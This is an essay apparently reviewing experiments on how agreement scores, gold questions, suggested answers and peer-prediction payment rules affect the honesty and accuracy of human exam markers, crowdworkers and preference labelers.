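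The most obvious difference between the experiments is that Attali's markers learned why a score was correct, whereas the teachers saw only that theirs was too high or too low. The German researchers suggest something similar. The teachers also had at most five rounds of feedback, while some training programs give more than fifty. They were unpaid, and they started out fairly close to the experts on the overall scale. The study was designed to detect an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. It is decent evidence that a few comparisons without explanations do little, but we can't infer much from it about how a daily score would affect someone whose pay depends on it.

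ETS's method takes the correct score and the explanation from a summary of what other markers gave, because having experts write feedback on so many answers would cost too much. The markers in Attali's experiments were therefore learning to match their colleagues. If those colleagues shared a mistaken habit, the feedback would teach the habit along with a persuasive reason for it. The observers who saw only their agreement with a partner moved away from the criterion while their score rose, which suggests that this can happen. Neither Attali's experiments nor the German study used a reference known to be wrong, so they can't distinguish better judgment from better prediction of the reference.

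### The case for one standard

Exam boards have a good reply to Linacre, which is that candidates need consistent marking more than they need independent markers. A candidate whose essay goes to one marker gets no benefit from the range of opinion among the other thousand, and can lose a university place because that marker is strict. Sundqvist and colleagues make this argument on grounds of equity, and ETS similarly argues that a lack of standardization "can lead to all sorts of bad outcomes". The stakes can be even higher. Volkov, Chang and colleagues (2017), who proposed an online method for markers to compare their scores with experts', work with a Canadian English test that people take to apply for immigration and citizenship.

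The other half of the defense is that the rubric determines the right mark. If an exam asks for two supporting details, markers should count details, and a marker who rewards elegant prose instead is making errors. On this view, markers do nothing wrong by learning to predict the expert's score, because the expert is applying the rubric and predicting that score is how they learn to apply it too.

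The American exam of 2017 provides solid evidence that standardization can work. Its 1,329 markers gave 644,670 scores to the hidden answers and missed the experts' scores by an average of 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Differences between markers accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy and differences between teams for less than 1%, compared with 22% for differences between the answers. The markers' accuracy as a group did not change over time. They couldn't tell which answers were being checked, so they can't have saved their effort for those. A-level teams had differed a great deal in 2003, but the American teams, who trained from scripted lessons, hardly differed. That suggests scripted training keeps teams from developing their own habits, but the two exams differed in too many ways to be sure.

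These figures cover answers about a paragraph long, because the analysis left out the full essays. Essay marking seems to be less stable. Measurement Incorporated, a scoring company, found that markers in a large program became slightly stricter on some essay traits from one year's exam to another and moderately more lenient on others, but it estimated that the combined drift changed students' final scores by less than one point.

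The argument from the rubric is also weaker for essays. A-level markers' marks differed from the principal examiner's by about twice as much on papers that called for one overall judgment as on papers with element-by-element rubrics. If two careful readers would place an essay in different bands, the rubric doesn't determine one right mark, and a marker who gives the principal examiner's mark anyway is following the examiner's taste.

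Boards can also raise agreement by tightening the rubric instead of controlling markers more closely. The Center for Assessment describes a rubric that originally called for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised version called for "the required concept" and two supporting details. Changes like this raised agreement by up to 30%, and the Center says the scores remained valid. That may be true, but markers no longer had to judge whether an explanation was thorough. Some of the gain came from removing a judgment on which markers differ, which makes sense only if the exam doesn't need to assess thoroughness.

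Agreement alone doesn't show that marks are accurate, so defenders of monitoring have to rely on the experts' scores for the hidden answers and assume those scores are right.

### Retreat to middle scores

A common worry is that monitored markers play safe by avoiding high and low marks, and they do have an incentive to. Suppose a marker believes that an essay deserves a 6, the top mark, and expects the second marker to give it a 4 with a probability of 30%, a 5 with 40% or a 6 with 30%. If she gives it a 6, there is a 30% chance that the two marks will differ by more than a point and a third marker will step in. If she gives it a 5, there is no chance of that, and her chance of an exact match rises from 30% to 40%. Her mark is then a point lower than she thinks the essay deserves, but the agreement statistics don't show this.

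Qualifying tests can add to the incentive. On the American exam, a score two points off automatically failed a test set, but the scale ran from 0 to 2, so a score of 1 carried no such risk. Markers still could not give everything a 1, because they had to match seven scores in ten exactly. The automatic-fail rule was also useful, since markers who had given a score two points off in the qualifying test, and passed on another set, were slightly less accurate in the real marking.

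Markers can conform without giving only middling scores, however. The judges in Linacre's table agree almost perfectly and use every score from 1 to 6. If a marker is confident that her colleague will also find an essay brilliant, the safe mark is a 6. Markers probably move toward the middle only when they are unsure how others will score, which is most likely with unusual work.

Eckes and Jin measured how strongly individual markers favored the middle of the scale in two sets of data from the German entrance exam, one with 18 markers and 307 candidates and the other with 12 markers and 206 candidates. Some markers clustered their grades around the middle, and others favored the extremes. Correcting for these habits moved candidates by an average of about four places in the ranking in the first set and three and a half in the second. If a course had admitted the top 20 candidates in the first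 set, three of them would have lost their places without the correction.

The habit of marking toward the middle exists and affects people's results, but Eckes and Jin did not compare monitored markers with unmonitored ones, so their study can't show whether monitoring causes it. Their model would also miss a shift toward the middle by all the markers at once. It multiplies each marker's centrality by a set of grade boundaries common to all the markers, so it can detect only how markers differ from one another. If they all shifted together, the boundaries would appear to move apart, and each marker would look normal.

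The closest existing evidence comes from the interviewers who received annual reports. They used more of the scale after the first report but less of it by the end, so the result is inconclusive. A proper test would give the same essays to markers with and without the third-marker rule, and check whether those under the rule gave fewer top and bottom marks to essays that experts had scored at those extremes. Until someone does that, the idea that the rule makes markers favor middle scores is only a reasonable prediction from their incentives.

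Whether labelers could play safe with a middle answer would depend on the form of the question. Those who must choose between two responses can't, but those who can also answer "slightly better" or "about the same" might do so to limit how much a wrong guess about the reference lowers their agreement score.

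## Crowdworkers paid, penalized or corrected by agreement

Crowdworkers do small paid tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and many of those tasks involve labeling data. Experiments on them are therefore direct evidence about labelers, though not about people who compare chatbot replies. Researchers have threatened crowdworkers with a penalty for disagreeing, given them points for matching a stranger, corrected them with gold questions, and shown them an answer before they gave their own. Most of the experiments on scoring used questions with a right answer, so their results apply more to judgments of fact than to judgments of taste.

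### A penalty announced in advance

In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) hired workers online to classify a website's content under 14 conditions with different social and financial incentives. Most of the incentives had weak effects. Workers were more accurate when the researchers combined money with a reason to think about how other workers would answer. In one of the two most effective conditions, the researchers threatened to penalize workers for disagreeing with others. In the other, they used the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule under which workers also predict their colleagues' answers.

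The study measured accuracy rather than agreement, so the threat seems to have improved the workers' judgment. That makes sense for factual questions, such as whether a page contains a video, because the surest way to give the same answer as everyone else is to look at the page.

The workers knew the rule before they started but did not see a running score. A labeler who sees one can use it to work out where the reference departs from the guideline. Someone who knows only that disagreement will be penalized has to imagine a typical colleague, like the essay markers who aim for a consensus they can't see. The experiment is decent evidence that expecting a comparison makes people more accurate about facts, but it can't show what they would have learned from seeing the results.

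### Points for matching a stranger

Huang and Fu (2012), in *Systematic Analysis of Output Agreement Games*, came closer to testing a visible agreement score. They paid 150 workers five cents each to rate 20 pairs of sentences from 0 (on different topics) to 5 (completely equivalent), and split them evenly among five versions of the page. After each item, four versions showed whether the worker's answer was the same as, similar to or much different from that of one randomly chosen earlier worker. Two of these also falsely presented the earlier worker as online at the same time.

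| What workers saw | Good labels |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 59% |
| Feedback | 62% |
| Feedback from a supposed live partner | 64% |
| Feedback, points and a leaderboard | 69% |
| Feedback, points and a leaderboard, with a supposed live partner | 68% |

An exact match earned five points, and each further match in a row earned five more than the last. An answer one step away earned two points, and one further off lost five. The points had no cash value. Feedback alone made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.27), but workers who also had points and a leaderboard did significantly better than those with feedback alone.

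However, the measure of quality would not separate careful readers from workers who successfully guessed the usual answer. Huang and Fu counted a label as good if it was less than one point from the gold standard, which was the average rating of five other crowdworkers. They also left out five sentence pairs on which the most common answer among their own 150 workers did not fit the gold standard, though they report similar results for all 20 pairs.

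I​n practice the workers had little chance to learn how to guess. The feedback gave the size of a gap but not its direction, it came from one person's answers, and the job ended after 20 items. More care is the likelier explanation, and it is the one Huang and Fu prefer. In their model, a worker either makes an effort and finds the right label or picks one of the six at random. If effort has a cost e, between 0 and 1, a share 1 − e of workers make the effort without points. If each match brings enjoyment worth G, the share becomes

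(1 − e) / (1 − 5G/6)

With e = 0.6 and G = 0.3, it rises from 40% to 53%, because a worker gains more from effort when the other person is also likely to be making an effort. But the model leaves out workers who skip the reading and give whatever answer is usually popular, which is the behavior that would worry someone collecting preference data.

Huang and Fu also concluded that poor feedback did no harm. The quality of a worker's label was almost unrelated to the quality of the label used to check it, with correlations of 0.04 and 0.07 in the two versions with points. However, workers received the check only after answering, so any harm would appear in their later labels, which this comparison leaves out.

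A 2013 experiment by the same researchers had workers count the nouns in a list of 30 words. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) reports that a bonus for matching one random worker increased accuracy more than a comparison with a gold standard did. Workers also improved when the researchers merely told them that their answers would become the standard for evaluating others. Since these workers had no reference to predict, this result suggests that they took more care.

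### A misleading hint

Faltings and colleagues noticed that the earlier experiments on paying for agreement used tasks whose possible answers were about equally likely. A worker who wanted to match others without doing the work had no obvious answer to fall back on. They supplied one. Their workers counted the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones visible in a photograph of a crowd, which contained 34. Some workers also read that such images contained 60 on average. The figures below are the distance between each group's average count and 34:

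| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 cents for matching another worker within one | 0.35 | 3.34 |
| 1 cent | 0.15 | 2.84 |

The hint led workers paid to match one another no further from the truth than it led workers paid a flat five cents, even though 60 was the obvious number for the first group to agree on. If anything, it misled them less, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). This is some evidence against the idea that people paid for agreement will follow any common cue, at least when they can count the objects in front of them.

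The experiment is weaker evidence that the bonus helped. Workers who got one cent and no bonus did at least as well as those who could earn four cents more. The averages also vary in ways that are hard to explain. One group was promised a bonus for "a reasonable count" and given a correct hint of 34, but its average was still off by 9.10. The Bayesian truth serum, in Shaw and colleagues' wording, also did badly here, and more workers found the task difficult.

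Changing the payment had a clearer effect. When a match near 60 earned one cent and a match anywhere else earned six, the error under the misleading hint fell to 0.80, significantly below the 5.63 for a flat five cents. A platform can do this only if it knows which answer workers are likely to fall back on.

### What the mix of gold questions teaches

Workers can learn much more from gold questions with explanations than from a message about one stranger. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) tested how the mix of correct answers among the gold questions affects workers' other answers. Workers labeled product search results from a large shopping site as "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" or "Spam". For the search "iphone", an iPhone was "Matching" and an iPhone case was "Not Matching". Experts at the retailer had written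 the answer key.

Le and colleagues randomly divided 255 workers among five versions of the job. The versions differed in their mix of gold answers but used the same test items, 83% of which were "Not Matching". Workers first had to pass a training module of 20 search results, and then got five gold questions for every 20 results. Whenever they missed one, the page showed the right answer and the reason for it. Workers who missed too many had to stop.

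| Gold questions that were "Not Matching" | Average accuracy of workers | "Not Matching" items they recognized | Estimated share of their answers that were "Not Matching" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69% | 70% | 64% |
| 23% | 71% | 71% | 66% |
| 47% | 75% | 77% | 69% |
| 56% | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| 84% | 79% | 83% | 75% |

The last column is calculated approximately from the published recall (the share of "Not Matching" items that workers recognized) and precision (the share of their "Not Matching" answers that were right). Workers answered "Not Matching" about 11 percentage points more often when that answer dominated the gold questions than when it was rare, so the reference answers on some items had changed workers' answers on others.

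Le and colleagues think that honest workers formed an idea of how common each answer was and applied it to new items. That would be a form of predicting the reference answer, though probably an innocent one. But workers who had rarely seen a "Not Matching" example may also just have been worse at recognizing one. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because changing the mix of answers changes both what workers expect and the examples they learn from.

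Individual accuracy was highest when the gold questions resembled the real items, but it's a poor measure here because a worker who always answered "Not Matching" would have been right 83% of the time, more often than the average worker in any group. The majority vote was most accurate, at 87.7%, in the group whose gold questions were 47% "Not Matching". In the group whose gold questions were 84% "Not Matching", individual workers were more accurate, but the majority vote was right only 85% of the time, probably because these workers had come to expect the same answer and so made the same mistakes.

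Le and colleagues recommend gold questions with an even mix of correct answers, which also prevents workers from passing by always giving the same answer. The advice is sensible, but the evidence is weak. Only 17 to 37 workers in each group passed the training, and the researchers reported no significance tests. Some workers may also have done earlier versions of the job, in which about 80% of the items were "Matching".

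Showing workers their accuracy can help with factual work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* describes a project in which workers drew boxes around objects in images. Of the standard methods the researchers tried for improving quality, only visible gold questions, which told workers from time to time how accurate they were, worked. With refinements, this method improved the accuracy of the boxes by 7%. A worker can hardly guess where the reference box is without finding the object, so in this task predicting the reference is much the same as doing the job properly.

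### Seeing an answer instead of a score

Labelers can immediately copy an answer they see on the screen, which they can't do with an agreement score. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) advises task designers to ask whether workers can see how other people evaluated an item. It cites a 2018 study by Eickhoff in which displaying other workers' judgments affected judgments of relevance.

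Showing workers a suggested answer can also affect more than whether they give that answer. In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher (2018) paid American workers a dollar to describe a photograph of a smiling bartender, firefighter or police officer. For each job there were pictures of a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. Some workers also saw the same three "popular tags" with every picture: "smile", "strong" and "clever". Otterbacher had chosen the tags, and workers earned nothing extra for using them.

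The experiment looked for a subtle kind of stereotyping, in which people tend to describe someone who fits their expectations in abstract terms, such as "professional", and someone who doesn't in concrete ones, such as "holding a hose". Otterbacher analyzed 1,260 descriptions by white native English speakers. Without the tags, workers used more subjective words for white bartenders than for Black ones, but descriptions of men and women did not differ significantly in any job. With the tags, the racial difference among bartenders remained, and workers also used more subjective words for male bartenders and firefighters than for female ones. White men used more of them for other white men than for everyone else.

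Subjective words increased unevenly across the people in the pictures, which suggests that workers did not only imitate the tags but applied the style of description they encouraged according to their own expectations. However, Otterbacher analyzed the two conditions separately and did not test directly whether the tags changed the size of each bias. Contrary to the theory's predictions, a gender difference appeared for bartenders but not for police officers. The study also had no group that saw the same words under a neutral heading, so it can't show whether it mattered that the tags were presented as popular.

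Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far workers follow suggested answers on a subjective task. Their main experiment used 200 quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five workers read each quotation and chose whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". One group worked alone. Other groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. In all, 410 people took part, including those in smaller experiments with another model and another set of conversations.

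When workers saw no suggestions, at least three of the five chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. When they saw the suggestions, that figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the page presented them. All five chose only 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions, but 38% when the themes were already highlighted. Naming AI as the source made little apparent difference.

The workers do not seem to have been merely lazy. They took at least as long as the group without suggestions, though part of their time went to rating the suggestions, and they failed simple comprehension checks about as often. They also reported more confidence in their answers. Some may have found the suggestions persuasive, and since the themes are open to interpretation, GPT-4's choices were not necessarily wrong. But the labels changed enough to alter the conclusions someone would draw from them. "Basing decisions on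 data" went from the least common personal motive for vaccination, with 4 quotations, to tied for second most common, with 19.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored its themes against the workers' majority choices using the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. The same themes scored 0.47 against workers who had not seen the suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had. A labeling company that monitored only agreement would have recorded better work by both the people and the model.

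These changes are much larger than those feedback alone produced in Huang and Fu's experiment, though the tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison. A platform that wants independent judgments should probably worry more about showing labelers an answer in advance than about telling them afterward whether they matched. The two can also reinforce each other if a labeler's score depends on a reference that resembles the model's suggestions, because accepting a suggestion is then both the easiest choice and the one most likely to raise the score.

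### Scores on questions of taste

The experiments with scores tell us little about questions that have no right answer. Faltings and colleagues describe a study by Harris in which workers rated from 1 to 5 how well job applications fitted a job description. Rewards for agreeing with a human resources expert, or penalties for disagreeing, significantly affected accuracy, and rewards worked best. But accuracy was measured as agreement with the expert, so the workers may only have become better at guessing the expert's preferences.

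None of these studies randomly assigned which workers would see how often they agreed with a majority on subjective items. No published experiment seems to have done so, although the literature is scattered and one may exist. Huang and Fu had doubts about extending their result to tasks with a less clear standard, and suggested testing that next.

The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Three groups of labelers could choose between the same pairs of poems. The first group would see a running score of their agreement with readers who like rhyme, the second would see their agreement with readers who dislike it, and the third would see no score. If the scores only made people read more carefully, the first two groups' choices should not move in opposite directions. If they did, the researchers could remove the scores, promise that nobody would compare the answers any longer, and see whether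 the difference lasted on new pairs.

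## Games that pay people for matching another person's answer

When nobody can look up the right answer, a platform can pay labelers for matching someone else's. Economists and computer scientists treat such payments as games, in which each person's most profitable answer depends on what the others are likely to say. A simple probability calculation shows when a labeler earns more by predicting the reference answer than by judging honestly. Researchers have also tested whether people find the profitable answer, though not with labelers who compare chatbot replies.

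### When honesty stops paying

Suppose two labelers separately decide which of two responses, A or B, is better. Each recognizes the better one 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and both earn a bonus if their answers match. B looks better to the first labeler.

If A and B were equally likely to be better before she read them, there is now an 80% chance that B is. An honest colleague will then say B with probability

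0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The first product is the chance that B is better and the colleague notices, and the second is the chance that A is better and the colleague says B by mistake. She has a 68% chance of the bonus if she says B and a 32% chance if she says A, so her honest answer is also the one more likely to match.

Now suppose the project always shows a newer model's response as A, and she has learned that A is better in 90% of pairs. In 1,000 pairs, B is better in 100 and looks better to her in 80 of those. A is better in the other 900, but B looks better to her by mistake in 180. When B looks better to her, it therefore really is better only 80 times in 260, or 31% of the time. An honest colleague will say A with probability

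0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.615

She now does better to say A, although B looked better to her. The switch comes when A is better in 80% of pairs, because her expectation is then as reliable as her own judgment. A labeler who recognizes the better response only 60% of the time would switch at 60%, so labelers are most tempted to follow their expectations on hard items.

Saying A is a reasonable guess here, since A probably is better, but it hurts whoever collects the labels. If all labelers always say A, they are right 90% of the time but tell the developer nothing new. An honest labeler is right only 80% of the time, but the majority of five honest labelers is right 94% of the time. That majority also picks B in 94% of the pairs where B is better, while labelers who always say A get all of those pairs wrong.

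On questions of taste, a labeler can also be tempted to give the majority's answer even when she doesn't doubt her own judgment. If she dislikes rhyme and knows that 70% of her colleagues like it, she will match more often by choosing the rhyming poem, though their preference gives her no reason to think hers is mistaken.

### What two strangers both know

The best-known matching game is the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two strangers see the same picture and separately type words that describe it, and they score when both have typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2013) report in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that players labeled more than 100 million images this way. Very common words are the easiest to match, so the designers declared some words "taboo" and gave no points for them.

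Waggoner and Chen call any scheme that pays people according to how closely their answers agree "output agreement". They proved that it can draw out common knowledge, meaning what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. It doesn't reliably draw out what only one of them knows. Lehmann (2024), who reviews more than 25 payment schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx. If she doubts that her partner will recognize the subspecies, she has a better chance of being paid if she types "lynx". This does little harm if the researchers only want to find pictures of wild cats, but they lose the extra knowledge of anyone who knows more than her colleagues.

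One of Waggoner and Chen's examples shows how far the problem can go. Here it is with two labelers and three kinds of response pair:

| Kind of pair | How common | Better response | Second labeler's honest answer | First labeler's best answer for matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A | A | A |
| 2 | 35% | B | A | A |
| 3 | 25% | B | B | A |

The first labeler can tell kind 1 from the others, so she always knows which response is better. The second labeler recognizes only kind 3, and otherwise guesses A, which is slightly more likely to be better. When the first labeler sees that B is better, she can't tell whether the pair is of kind 2 or 3. Kind 2 makes up 58% of those pairs, so the second labeler will probably say A, and the first says A to match. If the second labeler works this out, she will say A even when she can see that B is better. They then agree every time and are wrong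 on 60% of the pairs.

Waggoner and Chen don't claim that people reason this way. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion, and Lehmann cites an argument by Carvalho and colleagues that this error helps keep players honest in matching games. A labeler who dislikes rhyme and assumes that everybody else does too will see no conflict between her own choice and the popular one. But seeing her agreement score could correct her mistake and so remove her reason to be honest.

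These games can also go wrong when people must report a matter of degree as one of two answers. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyzes people who sense the quality of an essay by degrees but can report only "high" or "low". Suppose someone reads a borderline essay and thinks a colleague is slightly more likely to say "high". She is paid for matching, so she says "high" too. As others do the same, "high" becomes more common, so it now pays to say "high" for slightly worse essays as well, and the standard keeps falling. In this model, unless the two answers are exactly balanced at the borderline, the drift continues until everyone gives the same answer to everything. Preference labelers face a similar choice when they must pick a winner from two nearly equal responses, though no one has shown that their standards drift in this way.

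### Betting on a colleague's answer

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a remedy called peer prediction in 2005. The organizer uses each person's answer to calculate what someone with that impression should expect a colleague to answer, then pays the person according to how accurate that forecast is. To do this, the organizer must know beforehand how likely each answer is and how reliable people's impressions are.

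In the earlier example, where A is better in 90% of pairs, a labeler to whom B looks better should expect her colleague to say B with a probability of 38%. If A looks better to her, she should expect it with a probability of 22%. If she says B, the organizer enters the 38% forecast for her, and if she says A, the 22% forecast. To score a forecast q, one can use the Brier rule, an example given by Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*. For two possible answers it simplifies to

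score = 1 − 2 × (outcome − q)²

where the outcome is 1 if the colleague says B and 0 otherwise. When B looks better to her, she can expect an average score of 0.53 for saying B and 0.47 for saying A. Honesty now pays, even though she will probably disagree with her colleague.

Answering honestly is worthwhile only if the colleague is honest too. If everyone always says A, the 22% forecast is nearly right every time and each person scores 0.91, compared with an average of 0.63 if everyone is honest. Always saying A is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to change. The answers are also uninformative, since they don't depend on the responses.

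Waggoner and Chen proved that if people choose from a fixed list of answers, and the organizer can compare those answers only with one another, at least one equilibrium exists in which everybody ignores the item. One common remedy is to verify a small share of the answers, as platforms do with gold questions. Another is to add trusted participants who always answer honestly.

Payments can also be adjusted to make honesty pay better than the alternatives, as Kong and colleagues did for questions with two answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, and proves that honest answers earn at least as much on average as those in any other equilibrium. Other equilibria could pay equally well, though, and people don't necessarily choose the best-paid one.

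### The candy experiment

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested how people behave when a payment rule allows both honest and uninformative equilibria. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played children collecting candy on Halloween. They visited one of two equally likely types of house, where either 20% or 70% of the candies were M&M's and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one candy and told a clown which kind it was, truthfully or not. The clown paid the players according to their claims.

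The same three or four players repeated this for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but each saw the payment rule and a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. Payments ranged from $0.10 to $1.50 a round, and each player received $1 plus the average of their payments. For comparison, another group of workers played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Gao and colleagues used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy, and a simpler classification of the groups gave almost the same results.

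| Payment per round | Players | Honest players | Groups that settled on fixed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 for matching on M&M's, $1.20 on gummy bears | 309 | About 15% throughout | 46% all claimed M&M's |
| $1.50 for matching on either | 312 | 32% at the start | 36% all claimed gummy bears |
| Highest for agreeing with two of three others | 412 | 20% throughout | Under 5% |
| The same, but only $0.15 if all four agreed | 412 | 16% throughout | Under 2% |
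| Flat $0.90, playing alone | 411 | About 67% throughout | Does not apply |

The second rule is plain output agreement, under which honesty was the best response to honest partners. By telling the truth, a player with an M&M would match an honest partner 59% of the time, and a player with a gummy bear 66% of the time. But a fully honest group would earn only $0.98 a round, while a group that always claimed gummy bears earned $1.50. Over a third of the groups settled on always claiming gummy bears without communicating. Players wrote afterward that they had deliberately coordinated on gummy bears because those were slightly more common, at 55% of candies.

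The third and fourth rules, which made unanimous claims unstable or unprofitable, prevented most groups from settling on fixed claims but didn't make players honest. More than half of the players under the third rule made nearly random claims, perhaps because they couldn't work out a good strategy. No group under either rule became fully honest. One dishonest player was enough to disqualify a group, but the share of individual players who were honest throughout was also far lower than under flat pay.

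The experiment is good evidence that people can learn to coordinate on an empty answer when it pays. It is weaker evidence that paying people for matching makes them less honest than flat pay does, because the flat-pay players also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, which may explain some of the difference.

The game also made honesty unusually easy and coordination unusually attractive. Players only had to report a candy they could see, so those on flat pay saved no effort by lying. The instructions presented false claims as perfectly acceptable, but Kong and colleagues point out that someone running a real survey would encourage people to tell the truth. Most labelers have to read something before they can judge it, and they rarely work with the same two or three partners for 20 rounds. Labelers who see the majority answer after every item have something like the players' record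 of earlier claims, but each has much less influence on the majority's next answer.

### Paying more for surprising matches

An experiment by Faltings and colleagues is more favorable to paying for matches. Workers counted cameras and phones in a photograph, and a misleading hint led those paid for matching no further astray than those on flat pay. The workers counted only once, had many possible answers, and saw no record of what others had said. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, suggest that the number of possible answers may explain the difference from the candy experiment by making coordination harder. The lack of repetition seems at least as important, since most of the candy players who coordinated needed several rounds to do so.

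The payment that worked best in the counting experiment approximated a rule that Faltings and colleagues call the Peer Truth Serum. It divides the bonus for a match by how common the answer usually is:

bonus = constant / usual share of that answer

In the example where A is better in 90% of pairs, honest labelers say A 74% of the time and B 26% of the time. Suppose a match pays 1 divided by the answer's usual share. A labeler to whom B looks better has a 0.385 chance of matching by saying B and a 0.615 chance by saying A, so B pays 0.385 / 0.26 = 1.48 on average and A pays 0.615 / 0.74 = 0.83. The labeler therefore earns more by saying B, even though it matches less often. This payment rule rewards honest answers when the usual shares reflect what people expected before looking at the item, and when seeing an answer raises their estimate of its frequency by a larger proportion than their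 estimate of any other answer's frequency.

Workers who had read the misleading hint of 60 gave more accurate answers under a simplified version of this rule than under an ordinary matching bonus, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The rule paid much less for matching at 60, which may have helped partly by showing workers that 60 was a poor choice. When the hint was the correct count of 34, matches near 34 also paid less, but the average error was still only 2.17, so the rule didn't simply push workers away from whatever number they had read.

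This rule can also fail if people coordinate, because if everybody gave the rarest answer, they would all match and collect the largest bonus. Faltings and colleagues consider this unlikely among separate crowdworkers, except where one answer is obviously the least likely. They also suggest calculating each answer's usual share from a group of similar tasks and not showing workers those shares.

Other designers pay labelers for how much more often they match on the same item than on different items. In the earlier example with even odds, two honest labelers match on 68% of shared items, and their answers to different items match 50% of the time by chance, so they earn the difference, 18 points. Labelers who always say A match 100% of the time either way and earn nothing. The calculation resembles the numerator of Cohen's kappa and has the same weakness. If the project shuffles the order of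 the responses, labelers who always choose the longer one will match on every shared item but on only half of the different ones, so they earn 50 points, far more than the honest pair.

Shnayder and colleagues used 325,523 grades that students had given one another in 17 online courses to simulate what would happen if people gradually switched to whichever strategy paid better. Under plain output agreement, the simulated population could end up giving one answer to everything even when at least half had started out honest. Payments based on comparing answers across several tasks led back to honesty from many more starting points. But Shnayder and colleagues chose the dishonest strategies in advance and did not include choosing answers by an irrelevant feature such as length.

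### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

Peer prediction and the Peer Truth Serum both depend on an estimate of how common each answer is likely to be. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking the participants. They give their own answer and also estimate what share of the others will give each answer. The truth serum then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

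answer score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Participants also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose labelers choose between two poems, A and B. Poem B gets 30% of the votes, but the group predicted only 20%, so each person who chose it scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Poem A gets 70%, but the group predicted 80%, so each person who chose it scores ln 0.875, or about −0.13. The truth serum therefore gives the higher score to the people a majority vote would count as wrong.

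This can favor honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence of how common that opinion is. In the 90% example, a labeler who prefers B expects 38% of her colleagues to say B, while one who prefers A expects only 22% to. The group's average prediction lies between those figures, so a labeler who prefers B expects B to be more common than the group predicts, even if she knows she is in the minority.

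The proof assumes that people start with the same expectations, draw conclusions from their own opinions in the same way, and believe the others are honest. It also needs a large group, because in a small one the share of people giving each answer varies too much by chance. Lehmann notes that the truth serum, like peer prediction, has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well. If labelers already know that opinion divides 70 to 30, their predictions will be correct and both answers will score about zero, so nobody will have a reason to prefer the honest one.

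### Does the truth serum make people more honest?

Few people could work out the best strategy from Prelec's formula, so most researchers who test it tell participants only that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method", because it works only if participants trust the claim. Lehmann judges that the assurance makes answers slightly but consistently more accurate; such studies can't show whether the scoring itself improves accuracy any further.

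An experiment by Weaver and Prelec, which Lehmann describes, left out the assurance that honesty pays. Participants said which names and terms they recognized, some of them invented, and saw their truth-serum score after each answer. They claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on. Nobody can recognize an invented name, so this is a rare case in which seeing a score based on other people's answers led people to give fewer answers known to be false. However, the experiment had only 27 participants. In a much larger online study by Frank and colleagues, people reported coin flips and dice rolls and earned more for certain results. Assuring them that honesty paid reduced false reports, but also showing them running scores made little further difference.

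Confusion may explain the truth serum's poor results in the counting experiment, where the average error was 7.23 even without a hint. Only 78% of workers found its instructions clear, compared with 95% under the other payment rules.

A better-known positive result has failed to replicate. In 2021 Schoenegger had people rate their agreement with philosophical statements about subjects such as torture and free will, and found that the truth serum changed the answers to four of seven. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated the test on 706 British participants with preregistered methods and analysis. They compared the truth serum with ordinary pay, ordinary pay plus a chance of a bonus, and predicting others' answers for no bonus. The truth serum made no significant difference from ordinary pay on any of the seven statements, though one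 result missed the strict significance threshold by less than 0.00001.

Lehmann suggests that the two studies may differ because they used different questions, but Schoenegger and Verheyen report using the same seven items and lengthening only one answer scale. Their study was too small to detect weak effects, and they did not rule out that the truth serum could work on other kinds of question. Even a clear difference would have shown only that people answered differently, because there is no independent way to check a person's view of free will.

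Neville and Williams (2025) also registered their study in advance. They expected people paid under the truth serum to agree with socially undesirable statements more often than people given ordinary pay, on the assumption that people usually hide such views. Among 877 people, those under the truth serum agreed less often. Neville and Williams concluded that their results "cast serious doubt" on the truth serum as a way to get honest answers to sensitive questions.

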